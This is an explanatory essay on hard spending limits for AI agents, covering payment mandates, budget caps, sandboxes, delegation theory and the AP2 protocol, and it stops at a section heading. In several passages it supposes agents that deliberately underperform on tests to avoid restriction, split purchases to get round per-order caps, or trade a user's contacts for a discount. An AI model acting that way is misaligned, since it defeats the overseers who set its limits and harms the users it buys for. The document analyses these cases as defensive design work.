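# Hard Spending Limits on AI Agents: When They Can Replace Judgment and When They Hide Misalignment

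## Hard limits, judgment and misalignment

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a command line. It reads the result of each call and chooses the next one until it finishes or stops. Some calls spend money, and some make changes that nobody can undo, so people who give an agent a task often set limits on what it can do.

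Suppose a runner tells an agent to buy running shoes for up to $150, from any of three named shops, before Friday. The $150 is a budget, or cap: a limit on an amount, which could equally be an amount of time, of tool calls or of tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter language models). The three shops form an allowlist, a list of the only payees, sites, files or actions that the agent may use. Friday is the expiry, the time after which the permission no longer works. A payment service can check all of this with one rule:

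*approve if (spent so far + price) ≤ $150, and the shop is on the list, and it is not yet Friday*

The running total matters. Without it the agent could buy three pairs at $149 each and pass the check every time.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, recommends recording an agent's permissions in much the same form, with fields for maximum cost, allowed tools and deadline. The equivalent in online shopping is a mandate, a signed digital record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy, with limits on price, payee and time. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is one specification for mandates.

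The rule above places no conditions on the shoes themselves. As written, it allows the agent to buy the wrong size, a $149 pair that another shop on the list sells for $95, or even a $149 raincoat. It also doesn't determine whether to buy at all, though a sensible helper who found only poor shoes in stock would buy nothing. These decisions depend on judgment, meaning the agent's own choice among the actions its limits permit, including stopping or asking. Loss inside the limit is harm or waste from permitted actions.

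In this case the loss cannot exceed $150 plus some irritation, and a runner who can bear that may not care much how good the agent's judgment is. The same reasoning fails for an allowlist of file operations that includes "delete", because the agent can delete the whole archive without exceeding its limits.

Developers also choose between rules and judgment when they decide how to steer the model itself. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it intends for its models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) argue that clear rules make most sense where errors are very costly, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where lacking a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Elsewhere they generally prefer judgment, because rules often fail to anticipate a situation and following them rigidly then produces poor results. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to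 the Model Spec* (2026) puts more weight on explicit rules but concedes that they will not cover everything that matters. A $150 cap does not enable an agent to avoid bad surprises or keep track of what a user intends over time, both of which the document says more autonomous systems will need to do.

### Hard and soft limits

A system outside the agent enforces a hard limit by refusing any action that would cross it. A soft limit only triggers a warning, or relies on the agent to respect it when asked. In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that a hard cap cuts a service off after a set monthly sum and returns errors, whereas a soft cap emails the owner, who may be asleep, while the program goes on spending. Willison admits that businesses dislike errors in their live applications, but expects most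 of them to dislike a surprise bill of more than $10,000 even more.

A typical soft limit for a language-model agent is a sentence in the prompt, such as "spend no more than $150." *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) calls this best-effort enforcement because an agent may ignore the number, and cites earlier work in which models often overran a tight token budget stated to them. OpenAI's rule requires an agent to keep to the agreed scope, even when stepping outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and to ask if it needs more. But OpenAI also states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document containing this rule, so the rule alone remains a soft limit. The limit becomes hard once the platform itself checks the recorded maximum and refuses any payment above it.

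This is why engineering guidance puts the check where the agent cannot override it. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* advises customers to place cost controls outside the agent's control loop and run them before each call, partly so that a manipulated prompt cannot get around them. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes a payment agent with no spending cap in its own code, and customers must rely on the account balance and outside policy rules.

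How strictly even an outside check can enforce a limit depends on what it knows before the agent spends. Providers report how many tokens a model call used only after the call ends, so a monitor that counts tokens can block the next call but cannot stop the one already running. In one trial, Ye and Tan halted a runaway agent with a 40,000-token budget after it had used 56,000. A program can instead reserve an estimated cost before each call and refuse any call that might exceed the remaining budget. Khan (2026) built such a mechanism in *Token Budgets* and saw no overruns in live tests, but its default estimate reserved four to six times the calls' actual cost. A cautious estimate will block some work that the budget could have covered.

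Whether a limit is hard is separate from whether it binds. A limit binds when it keeps the agent from going further than it otherwise would. If the agent was always going to buy a $90 pair, the $150 cap is hard but has no effect.

### The same check in a cockpit and a file system

Engineers were limiting controllers they could not fully trust long before language-model agents existed. In robotics and aviation, they use a safety filter, also called run time assurance or a shield, which checks each command from the controller and replaces unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a student pilot who passed out in a hard turn while flying an F-16 over Arizona in 2016. As the aircraft dived, an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without needing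 to know what was wrong with the pilot. The same kind of filter works whether the commands come from a person, conventional software or a neural network. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) relies on that property to put AI controllers behind a filter on spacecraft.

The closest equivalent in computing is the sandbox, a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) places a filter between a language model and its tools, with a list of the types of call permitted in each situation. The resulting guarantee applies to the filter regardless of the model, because a file system carries out "delete" in the same way for every caller. The paper tested the filter with seven different controllers, six of them built on openly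 available models, and found no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs.

A spending cap, a sandbox and a safety filter each check a proposed action, and some facts about the current state, against a rule. If the action breaks the rule, a cap or a sandbox blocks it, while a safety filter usually substitutes a safe command. None of them takes the purpose of the action as an input.

This omission is useful to engineers. Hobbs and colleagues note that the check gets no harder to verify as the controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the work when the controller changes, which is convenient when developers replace their models every few months. But the omission also limits what a passed check can prove. The same article distinguishes verification, which is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which is checking that it meets the user's needs.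 Comparing a $149 payment with a $150 cap can verify that the payment is within the limit, but it cannot validate that the runner has the right shoes. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes the same problem for robots, noting that a filter works only on actions, states and constraints in a form it can evaluate, and does not by itself determine whether a proposal makes sense. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend using filters in addition to some confidence in the controller, not as a substitute for it.

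A limit can also be so strict that the agent can't do its task. Baheri and Wei prove that a filter which permits nothing except stopping meets every safety target, and they call it "safe and useless." An empty list of shops would protect the runner's money in the same way, by preventing every purchase. So the number of violations alone is a poor measure of whether a limit has replaced judgment, because the agent also has to complete the task.

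### Why an agent presses against a limit

Suppose the payment log shows one refused request, in which the agent tried to pay $180. At least three different sequences of events could have led to it.

The agent may be misaligned. Misalignment is a lasting difference between what the agent's behaviour aims at and what its user wants, rather than a one-off error or a lack of skill. For example, if training has left the agent with a strong preference for premium brands, while the runner wants something cheap that will last, the agent will make the same kind of choice next month.

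The agent may instead have had the right goal but made a mistake, such as reading a price of 140 pounds as 140 dollars or forgetting the delivery charge.

The limit may also have been too low. Perhaps the runner typed $150 from memory, but her usual model now costs $180, which she would happily have paid. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes this as a recurring trade-off in which stricter rules at run time reduce the risk of disaster but may also block harmless requests.

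The rule refuses because 180 is more than 150, whichever history is true. Refusing is correct in every case, but it does almost nothing to help the runner decide what to do next. Raising the cap to $200 solves the problem only if the cap was too low. If the agent is misaligned, the higher cap gives it another $50 to spend, and if there is a currency bug, the bug stays unfixed. Leaving the cap alone and taking the refusal as proof that the system works is no better, because she then keeps either a faulty agent or a wrong number.

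The problem is worse below the cap, because the log shows no refusal. The agent that prefers premium brands finds a pair at $149, and the purchase meets the conditions on price, list and date. This is the main way a hard limit can hide misalignment. It blocks the misaligned purchases that would have been expensive enough to notice and lets the rest through as approved spending.

OpenAI sorts the causes differently. Its "misaligned goals" category includes both misunderstanding the task and being tricked by a third party, such as through an instruction hidden in a web page. Its "execution errors" category covers only tasks that the model understood but botched. For someone setting a budget, it is probably more useful to ask whether the problem persists. A misunderstanding that one correction fixes is an error, and so is a one-time purchase prompted by a hostile web page. An agent that keeps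 misreading the same user after several corrections is misaligned for practical purposes, even if nothing in its training justifies such a serious term.

To tell the causes apart, the user needs information that the limit does not use, such as whether the agent tries again, what it does when the cap changes, and how the user reacts to the refused item. If the user raises the cap to $250, an agent whose limit was too low will still buy the $180 pair, but an agent that prefers expensive items may well choose something at $240.

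### Three questions, and what could answer them

Spending limits can give false assurance. A person who has set a cap may check purchases less carefully or delegate more, and so lose more within the limit than the cap saves. Good records do not necessarily help. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a payment protocol whose records can show what information each party to a disputed transaction received. The protocol does not help, however, when the agent buys something the user did not approve. Very tight limits carry a different risk. OpenAI warns that requiring users to confirm trivial steps could train them to approve every request automatically.

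An agent that knows it has $150 may treat that sum as a target and spend more than it would have without a limit. Ye and Tan expect agents that can see their remaining budget to write concisely when it is tight and explore when it is ample. This is sensible, but it could also lead an agent to use up an ample budget. A $149 purchase doesn't show whether the cap raised or lowered spending. If the agent would otherwise have spent $180, the cap saved $31, but if it would have spent $90, the cap may have cost whoever runs the agent $59. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with the same agent under no cap or a different cap.

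Attempts to cross a spending limit might reveal misalignment if misaligned agents cause more of them than clumsy agents or badly set limits do. But the absence of attempts doesn't show that an agent is aligned, because an agent that knows the limit can stay within it without changing its aims.

Six kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and they differ in what they can establish. Theory can establish what follows from stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. To prove their guarantee, for example, Baheri and Wei assume that a short list of yes-or-no facts captures everything about the past that affects what happens next. They also calculate the effect of a small error in this assumption. If the omitted history can still shift the odds of the next outcome by η, the certified risk over T steps rises by up to Tη/2, which is ten percentage points for a task of 20 steps and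 an η of 0.01.

Published designs establish what a limit checks and, by omission, what it ignores. They say little about how people will use it.

Experiments can show the effect of a limit if nothing else changes, but often something else does. Ye and Tan ran agents on 70 programming problems with and without a "contract" and found that it cut token use by 90%. But the contract combined a hard cap of 50,000 tokens with fewer allowed attempts and prompts that described both limits to the agents. Runs under the contract used 3,461 tokens on average, so the token cap could have stopped very few of them.

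Field studies track real money over months or years, which no laboratory task does. But the people or agencies under a limit usually differ from those without one, and most of these studies concern humans, whose habits may not carry over to software.

Incident reports prove that a failure can happen, and sometimes how, but they can't be used to work out how often. Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents with no budget in place asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A hard cap would have reduced that bill, though nothing in the story suggests misalignment. Khan collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public bug reports but declines to estimate how common they are, because the search was only for failures. Causes are also hard to determine from reports. Two people who independently classified Khan's entries agreed closely on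 which were confirmed incidents (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on the mechanism behind each one (0.44).

Records of blocked actions come closest to answering the third question, because they capture attempts as they happen and in large numbers. They contain the action, the rule and the verdict, but seldom the agent's reason for trying it. They often lack the user's instruction too. For example, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

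## Theory: what a cap does when the agent and the user want different things

Economists would call the runner's situation a delegation problem. A principal (the runner) hands a decision to an agent that knows more about the circumstances but is biased, meaning it would choose differently than she would with the same information. She cannot correct the bias by paying or fining the agent, so she controls only which choices it may pick from. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, credit Bengt Holmström with first defining the problem in 1977. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, studied it within firms, between regulators and companies, and in politics. If the principal permits every choice, she gets the full benefit of the agent's knowledge and the full effect of its bias. Permitting only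 one choice eliminates both, and a cap falls somewhere between these extremes.

Applying this to software requires a definition of what an agent "wants". *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats an AI system's preferences as just shorthand for coherent behaviour. A bias of $20 then means that the agent, left alone, reliably spends $20 more than its user would like.

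### A cap of $80

Suppose an office manager has an agent order supplies every day. The right amount to spend each day is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only the agent knows it, because it reads the stock list. The agent always wants to spend $20 more than the right amount. The manager's loss is the square of the gap between the actual and the right amount, so overspending or underspending by $10 counts as 100, and by $20 as 400.

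Without a cap every order is $20 too large, and the expected loss is 400. Under a cap of *c* the agent spends either what it wants or *c*, whichever is less, and the expected loss becomes

*L(c) = [400 × (c − 20) + ((100 − c)³ + 20³) / 3] / 100*

The first term covers the days when the agent spends as much as it wants, and the second covers the days when the cap stops it. The slope of this curve is [400 − (100 − *c*)²] / 100, which is zero at *c* = 80, where the expected loss is (24,000 + 5,333) / 100, or about 293.

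Amador and Bagwell give a general condition that explains the answer. At the best cap, the amount spent must be right on average across the cases in which the cap stops the agent. Here, those are the cases in which the right amount is between $60 and $100, and the average of those amounts is $80.

Even the best possible cap removes only about a quarter of the loss. On 40% of days the agent spends exactly $80, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little. On the other 60% it overspends by the full $20, and the order appears in the payment log as an ordinary approved one. Those days account for 240 of the remaining loss of 293, or 82%.

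A small increase in the agent's bias can cancel the cap's benefit. If the manager feels protected by the $80 cap and stops correcting the agent, and its bias rises from $20 to a little over $24, her expected loss returns to 400, the same as before she had a cap.

With other biases the best cap is $100 minus the bias, until the bias reaches $50:

| Agent's bias | Best cap | Days at the cap | Loss without a cap | Loss with the best cap |
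| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | $95 | 10% | 25 | 23 |
| $20 | $80 | 40% | 400 | 293 |
| $35 | $65 | 70% | 1,225 | 653 |
| $50 | $50 | 100% | 2,500 | 833 |

At a bias of $50, the agent wants to spend at least $50 even on days when the office needs nothing, so under the cap it spends exactly $50 every day. The cap has fully replaced the agent's judgment, and the manager could get the same result from a standing order. In this model, a cap helps most when the agent's judgment is least useful. It cuts the loss by two thirds at a bias of $50, compared with 7% at a bias of $5.

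### When a cap is the best rule

Instead of a cap, the manager could forbid orders between $40 and $60 while allowing smaller and larger ones. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, explains why such gaps usually increase the expected loss. An agent that wanted to spend $45 drops to $40, and one that wanted to spend $55 jumps to $60, so average spending stays the same but the errors become more scattered, which squared loss penalizes. In the supplies example, this gap would add about 7 to the expected loss.

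Whether a gap can ever help depends mainly on how the user's needs are distributed. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that a single permitted range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their formal test. With a constant bias *b* and squared loss, the test is whether the density of needs, meaning how common each right amount is, falls by no more than a fraction 1/*b* per dollar as the amount rises. This limit is 5% per dollar at a bias of $20 and 20% at a bias of $5. The supplies example passes easily because its density is flat. The looser limit at small biases helps explain why Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational Delegation*, found that a cap is best for almost all distributions when the bias is small.

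Amador and Bagwell extend the case for caps beyond models with squared loss. Suppose the agent always wants to spend more than the user does, and their disagreement depends on the amount spent but not on the day's circumstances. A cap is then the best rule if larger needs are at least as common as smaller ones and the agent's payoff never curves more than twice as sharply as the user's.

A small change in needs can break the result. Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives an example that can be adapted to office supplies. Suppose the right order is $40 on a quiet day and $90 on a busy one, with equal odds, and the agent always wants to spend $10 more. If the manager permits only those two amounts, the agent picks the right one every time. On a quiet day it wants $50, which is closer to $40 than to $90. No cap can do this, because even the best one, $90, lets the agent spend $50 on quiet days,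 for an expected loss of 50. An allowlist of exact prices would therefore beat a budget if the manager knew both prices. Melumad and Shibano also found that with enough disagreement the best rule jumps from one decision to another instead of adjusting smoothly.

All these results assume that the user knows how her needs are distributed. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, drop that assumption and ask which rule has the smallest loss on the worst possible day. For biases of up to half the range of needs, no fixed cap improves on letting the agent do as it likes. Under the $80 cap, for example, the agent still overspends by $20 on a day when the office needs nothing. Randomly varying the permitted range does help, because no single kind of day then produces the largest loss every time. But by their formula, the best random rule lowers the worst-case loss at a bias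 of $20 only from 400 to about 393, which seems too small a gain to justify the confusion.

### What a cap hit reveals about the agent

The biased agent reaches the $80 cap on 40% of days. An unbiased agent with the same cap reaches it whenever the office needs $80 or more, which is 20% of days. Reaching the cap is therefore twice as likely with the biased agent as with the unbiased one (a likelihood ratio of 2).

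Hitting the cap is weak evidence of bias. If the manager initially thinks there is a 10% chance her agent has the $20 bias, one hit raises it to 18%. Eight hits in twenty days, the average for an agent with this bias, raise it from 10% to 47%. Hits are no stronger evidence of larger biases, because under the best cap for any bias up to $50, the biased agent hits the cap exactly twice as often as an unbiased one.

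More data may not settle the matter either. In a busier office, the right amount might be spread evenly from $20 to $120. An unbiased agent there, under the same $80 cap, would produce spending records exactly like those of the biased agent in the original office, however many years they covered. The manager can treat hitting the cap as a sign of misalignment only if she knows independently what her office requires.

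The amount of a refused request can be more informative than the refusal itself. If the agent doesn't know the cap, it submits the order it wants. Both kinds of agent request between $80 and $100 equally often, so those requests don't help distinguish them. Only the biased agent requests more than $100, which it does on 20% of days. A log that records only "refused" loses this information. An agent that knows the cap, however, can order $80 and never be refused.

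An agent that stays below its cap may still spend more than the user wants. Trade agreements similarly set maximum tariffs, and governments often charge less. Amador and Bagwell show that this happens under an optimal agreement when domestic industries press governments only mildly for protection. In their model, even those lower tariffs are higher than the trading partners would jointly choose.

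### Spending up to the limit

In the supplies example the agent wants a little more than its user does. An agent may instead care about quality and give no weight to money at all. Suppose a user wants a desk lamp, and a lamp costing *x* dollars is worth 10√*x* dollars to her. Her surplus is

*10√x − x = 25 − (√x − 5)²*

which is greatest at *x* = 25, where she pays $25 for a lamp worth $50 to her. An agent that maximizes quality alone will spend whatever it is allowed. Under a cap of $100 it buys a $100 lamp worth $100, which leaves her no surplus, although every check has passed. Under a cap of $25 it buys the lamp she would have chosen herself.

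The $25 cap works perfectly, but only because the user already knew the right amount to spend. If she doesn't know it, a moderate error does little harm, since a cap of $16 or $36 reduces her surplus by only $1. But a generous round number chosen to avoid trouble can eliminate her entire surplus.

The cap doesn't cause the overspending in either example. The standard model assumes that preferences are fixed, so an agent never spends more under a cap than it would without one. If it would have exceeded the cap, it spends up to the limit instead. The most plausible way for a cap to increase spending is that an agent unsure of what its user wants takes the cap as a hint. Somebody who writes "up to $100" probably isn't looking for a $25 lamp, so even a well-aligned agent might reasonably choose a more expensive one. If it settled on $50, the user would lose about $4 of her surplus. Experiments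 are needed to determine whether language models respond to budgets in this way.

Economists call what the agent would gain from one more dollar of budget the limit's shadow price. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) applies the same quantity to an agent's token budget. The shadow price is zero while tokens are left over and positive once the agent has used them all. The proposed controller raises its estimate of the shadow price as the budget runs down, which pushes the agent towards shorter reasoning.

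The shadow price measures misalignment only after we subtract the user's own gain from an extra dollar of spending. At the $25 cap, which is the right one, an extra dollar would gain the lamp agent $1 worth of quality and the user nothing. At the $100 cap, the agent would gain 50 cents' worth and the user would lose 50 cents. The shadow price is therefore higher at the right cap, but the difference between the agent's gain and the user's is $1 at both caps, which is the dollar of cost that the agent ignores. A perfectly aligned agent under a cap that was too tight would also have a positive shadow price, but its user would gain the same amount, so the difference would be zero.

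Even with this correction, the shadow price is zero whenever the limit isn't binding, so it doesn't reflect the $20 that the supplies agent overspends on 60% of days without reaching the limit.

### When the user doesn't know the bias

The office manager knew that her agent was biased toward spending $20 too much. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects that this kind of knowledge is unrealistic for AI systems, which seems right. If the agent is actually unbiased, the $80 cap designed for that bias makes it underspend on busy days, causing an expected loss of about 27 where there would otherwise be none. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has the $20 bias, the expected loss is 53 with the $80 cap and 40 with no cap. The $80 cap helps only when the chance of bias exceeds 20%. At a 10% chance, the best single cap is about $94.

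A user can sometimes learn how biased an agent is by letting it choose its own limits. Tanner shows that this depends on how much she dislikes large errors. If she dislikes them enough, she should give every agent the same cap. Otherwise she does better by offering a choice between an ordinary range with a cap and a range that allows larger amounts but forbids those in the middle. A strongly biased agent takes the ordinary range because it has little use for small amounts and dislikes losing the middle. A less biased agent accepts the gap because it values having both extremes available. So, contrary to what most people would assume, the agent that asks for permission to spend more is the more trustworthy one.

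The user might also test the agent before deciding what to permit, as AI companies do when they evaluate models before release. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can appear less capable than it is, but not more capable. If more capable agents are less biased, testing works as well as knowing the bias, because the agents that should get wide permissions benefit from showing their ability. If more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help. The user would want to restrict agents that score high, but they could avoid this by scoring low, so she can do no better than giving every agent the same permitted set.

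An agent may also be hostile rather than merely extravagant. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models an AI that wants either to help or to hurt its designer, who cannot tell which. A hostile agent in charge of the office supplies with a cap of $80 would spend nothing on busy days and $80 on quiet ones, for an expected loss of about 4,600. A fixed order of $50 a day would lose 833 whoever placed it. The $80 cap performs so badly here because it was designed for an agent that overspends, and it has no minimum to stop the agent from withholding what the office needs.

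### Harm outside the budget, and purchases in pieces

The delegation model treats a decision as a single number that alone determines the user's loss. A spending cap fits this model when the harm comes from overspending. If the harm comes from something else, the cap doesn't limit the agent's choices there, and a tight cap can even increase that harm. For example, an agent that wants a $95 item under an $80 cap could get a $15 discount by handing over its user's phone number and contacts.

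One response is to cap other quantities. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget with six ceilings, only one of which is on computing cost. The others include limits on the number of irreversible effects in a session and on the total damage its actions could do. Such ceilings extend the theory to some harms that money doesn't measure, but somebody has to choose the units. If each deletion counts as one irreversible effect, deleting a scratch file uses as much of the allowance as deleting the company's archive.

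Splitting is a simpler problem. An agent that wants to spend $115 under a cap of $80 per order can place two orders of $57.50, as human buyers do to stay under approval thresholds. If the agent can always do this, the cap has no effect, and the manager's expected loss returns to 400. The running total from the runner's payment rule fixes this, but it is harder to keep when an agent hands parts of its task to other agents. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a research coordinator that is limited to 100 paid calls to other software and creates workers, which create their own specialists. The paper's solution is to subtract each worker's allowance from the parent's budget in the same step that grants it. If it isn't yet known whether a payment went through, that money stays reserved.

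A cap on total spending can close a loophole and also make the agent choose among its own wants. Suppose the manager replaces the daily cap with a $1,000 cap for each twenty-day period, and the agent knows all twenty days' needs before it starts. It wants to spend about $400 more than the cap allows. Because it minds large shortfalls more than small ones, it trims every order by the same amount. Each order ends up close to the right size, and the expected loss per order falls from 293 under the daily cap to about 42. The cap works well here because the agent ranks its wants in the same order as the manager does. The agent will also spend the full $1,000 in almost every period, but in this case that is not a sign of a problem.

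This works only if the manager knows that an average day requires $50. If the true average were $70, the same budget would leave each order about $20 short. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) studies a user who knows nothing about her needs or how they are related, and wants the best worst-case guarantee. Under fairly broad conditions, she gains nothing from linking decisions. Even with better information, a cap on the total may not be the best way to link them. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that the best rule for two decisions is not simply a cap on their sum.

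### Justified purchases, and who pays for the rule

On 20% of days the office needs more than $80 worth of supplies. The cap blocks these orders even though the agent knows they are needed and the manager would agree if she saw the stock list. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* describes this as a normal property of the best cap rather than a design error. A higher cap would permit the justified purchases, but the agent would also use it for unjustified ones.

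Allowing exceptions to the cap in exchange for a burden, such as extra paperwork, doesn't help the user under the conditions given earlier for a cap to be best, which the supplies example meets. Amador and Bagwell model the burden as falling equally on the user and the agent, and the user loses as much from it as she gains from better decisions. Paperwork may deter a software agent even less, since filling in forms takes it very little effort.

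Asking a person is different because it brings in new information. If the manager checked the stock list every time the agent reached the cap and then set the right amount herself, the expected loss would fall from 293 to 240, but she would have to check on 40% of days. The remaining loss comes from orders that never reach her.

She could also drop the number and tell the agent to spend what is reasonable. Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when the law's requirements are worked out. Lawmakers do this before anyone acts if the law is a rule, while a court does it afterwards if the law is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later.

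A spending limit is a rule, so the user has to do the work of setting it in advance. To set the lamp cap at $25, she has to find out what lamps cost and how much a better one is worth to her, which is much of the work she hoped to delegate. The right cap is worth $25 more to her than a careless cap of $100. If finding it takes an hour, it may not be worth her time for one lamp. A company that buys five hundred lamps can spread the same hour over all of them.

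A standard leaves the work of interpreting "reasonable" to the agent, which may find it easy, and to whoever reviews the purchases. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out in advance what it requires, which favours rules. Knowing the requirements in advance matters even more when nobody can undo the agent's actions. A reviewer who decides on Friday that Tuesday's purchase was unreasonable can ask for a refund, but can do very little about an archive the agent should not have deleted.

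## Published designs: what payment and computing limits check

The runner who wants shoes by Friday has to turn her request into conditions that other people's software can test. AP2, short for Agent Payments Protocol, is an open format for writing such conditions. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and that the alliance announced the donation on April 28, 2026. The alliance is now using AP2 as one starting point for its own specifications, in a working group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa. As of August 2026, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2, so the details may change. A specification shows what a limit should check, but not how carefully shops and banks carry out the checks.

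### A purchase with the user absent

AP2 splits the runner's authorization into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers the money. The credential provider, which supplies her card or account details, checks this one, along with the card network and the merchant's payment processor. Each mandate starts out open, as a set of conditions, and the agent later closes it for one particular cart. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the sequence for a user who has left:

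1. The runner explains what she wants. Her shopping agent drafts the two open mandates and repeats back what it expects to buy.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows her the draft. She approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. She can now leave.
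3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed description of it.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that cart and signs them with its own key. A cryptographic fingerprint of the cart ties the two together.
5. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. If every condition holds, it issues a payment token.
6. The merchant compares the cart with the open checkout mandate and starts the payment. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart, and the agent receives signed receipts.

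*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats a language-model agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code to make every check. It also recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the job.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* and AP2's *Checkout Mandate* define the conditions that a user can set. These are the main ones:

| Condition | The check passes if |
| --- | --- |
| Amount range | the price is between the minimum and the maximum, in the right currency |
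| Allowed payees | the shop is on the list |
| Budget | this price plus all earlier purchases under the mandate is no more than the total |
| Recurrence | enough time has passed since the last purchase, and the agent has not used up its number of purchases |
| Execution date | the payment date falls within a set period |
| Payment instrument | the card or account is on the list |
| Line items | the cart contains the right number of acceptable products and nothing else |

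A purchase must meet all the conditions. Suppose the runner also wants new socks every month, and allows twelve monthly purchases of up to $15 each with a total budget of $120. If the socks cost $12, the budget runs out after ten months, and the eleventh purchase fails even though its price and date are allowed.

In AP2's worked example, the user authorizes the purchase of one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, in a women's size 9, from one shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200 and expires after an hour, and the agent pays $199. The example writes the $200 limit as 20000 because AP2 specifies amounts in cents. But a shorter example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50, which appears to be in dollars. A verifier that read 20000 as dollars would enforce a limit of $20,000.

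To prevent an agent from buying two pairs with one mandate, AP2 also forbids it from presenting the mandate again until it has received a rejection of the previous attempt. This rule governs the agent's own behaviour, so it is only a soft limit unless the verifiers also keep count.

### What the conditions leave out

The line-item check looks at the product IDs in the cart. In one of AP2's examples, the user accepts a red or a blue pair of shoes, plus one pair of socks. The cart passes if it contains the socks and one of the two pairs of shoes, but fails if it contains both pairs or no socks. The agent chooses between red and blue, and nothing checks whether it chose well.

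The user can reduce this discretion by listing a single product, as in the gold sneaker example. The limit then replaces most of the agent's judgment, but only because the user has already chosen the shoes.

Developers can add conditions to AP2, but each new one needs a data format and an algorithm for evaluating it. "Delivered by Friday" could be added this way, but "comfortable on long runs" could not unless somebody reduced it to a measurement. In an example from AP2's documentation, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price fits a standard condition, but the agent has to interpret "close to the main stage" unless somebody turns it into a list of acceptable tickets.

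AP2 has a partial remedy for vague requests. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase. This helps if the merchant recognizes the ambiguity and wants to resolve it, but it may prefer not to because it earns money from the sale.

The conditions may also be wrong from the start. The shopping agent drafts them after working out what the user wants, and how it does that is outside AP2's scope. If the runner asks for trail shoes and the agent lists road shoes, a purchase of road shoes will pass every later check because the mandate allows it. The main safeguard is for the runner to notice the mistake before she signs.

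After the purchase, the signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework to let banks outside AP2 see what a shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). This would help a bank detect a purchase that broke the shopper's conditions, but not a bad purchase that met them.

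### How a stated budget can remove a useful question

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested a rule that requires the user's confirmation when an AP2 agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets the request. The test included 24 ordinary requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. The rule required confirmation for all 16 that stated no budget and for none of the 8 that stated one.

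The design produces this result because the rule treats a stated budget as permission to spend up to that amount. All 16 questions were unnecessary because the more expensive product was always the right one, so on these requests a budget seems to improve results with no downside.

But suppose the agent prefers premium brands and the runner doesn't. It picks a $149 pair of shoes when a suitable pair costs $95. If she has stated no budget, the rule requires that she be asked whether she wants to spend the extra $54. She says no, and learns that her agent favors more expensive shoes than she does. If she has set a cap of $150, the purchase goes through without a question. She meant $150 as the most she would pay, but the rule treats it as consent to any price up to that amount.

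The value of asking the question depends on how often the runner says no. If one in ten of the more expensive choices is unwanted and wastes $54, each question saves $5.40 on average. That seems worth a few seconds of attention, provided the runner reads the question and doesn't approve it out of habit.

She could keep both protections by setting two numbers, such as a $150 cap and a $110 price above which the agent must ask. Fireblocks supports this combination for company accounts, where a policy rule can require a person to approve payments above a threshold.

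### Settings that do not limit spending

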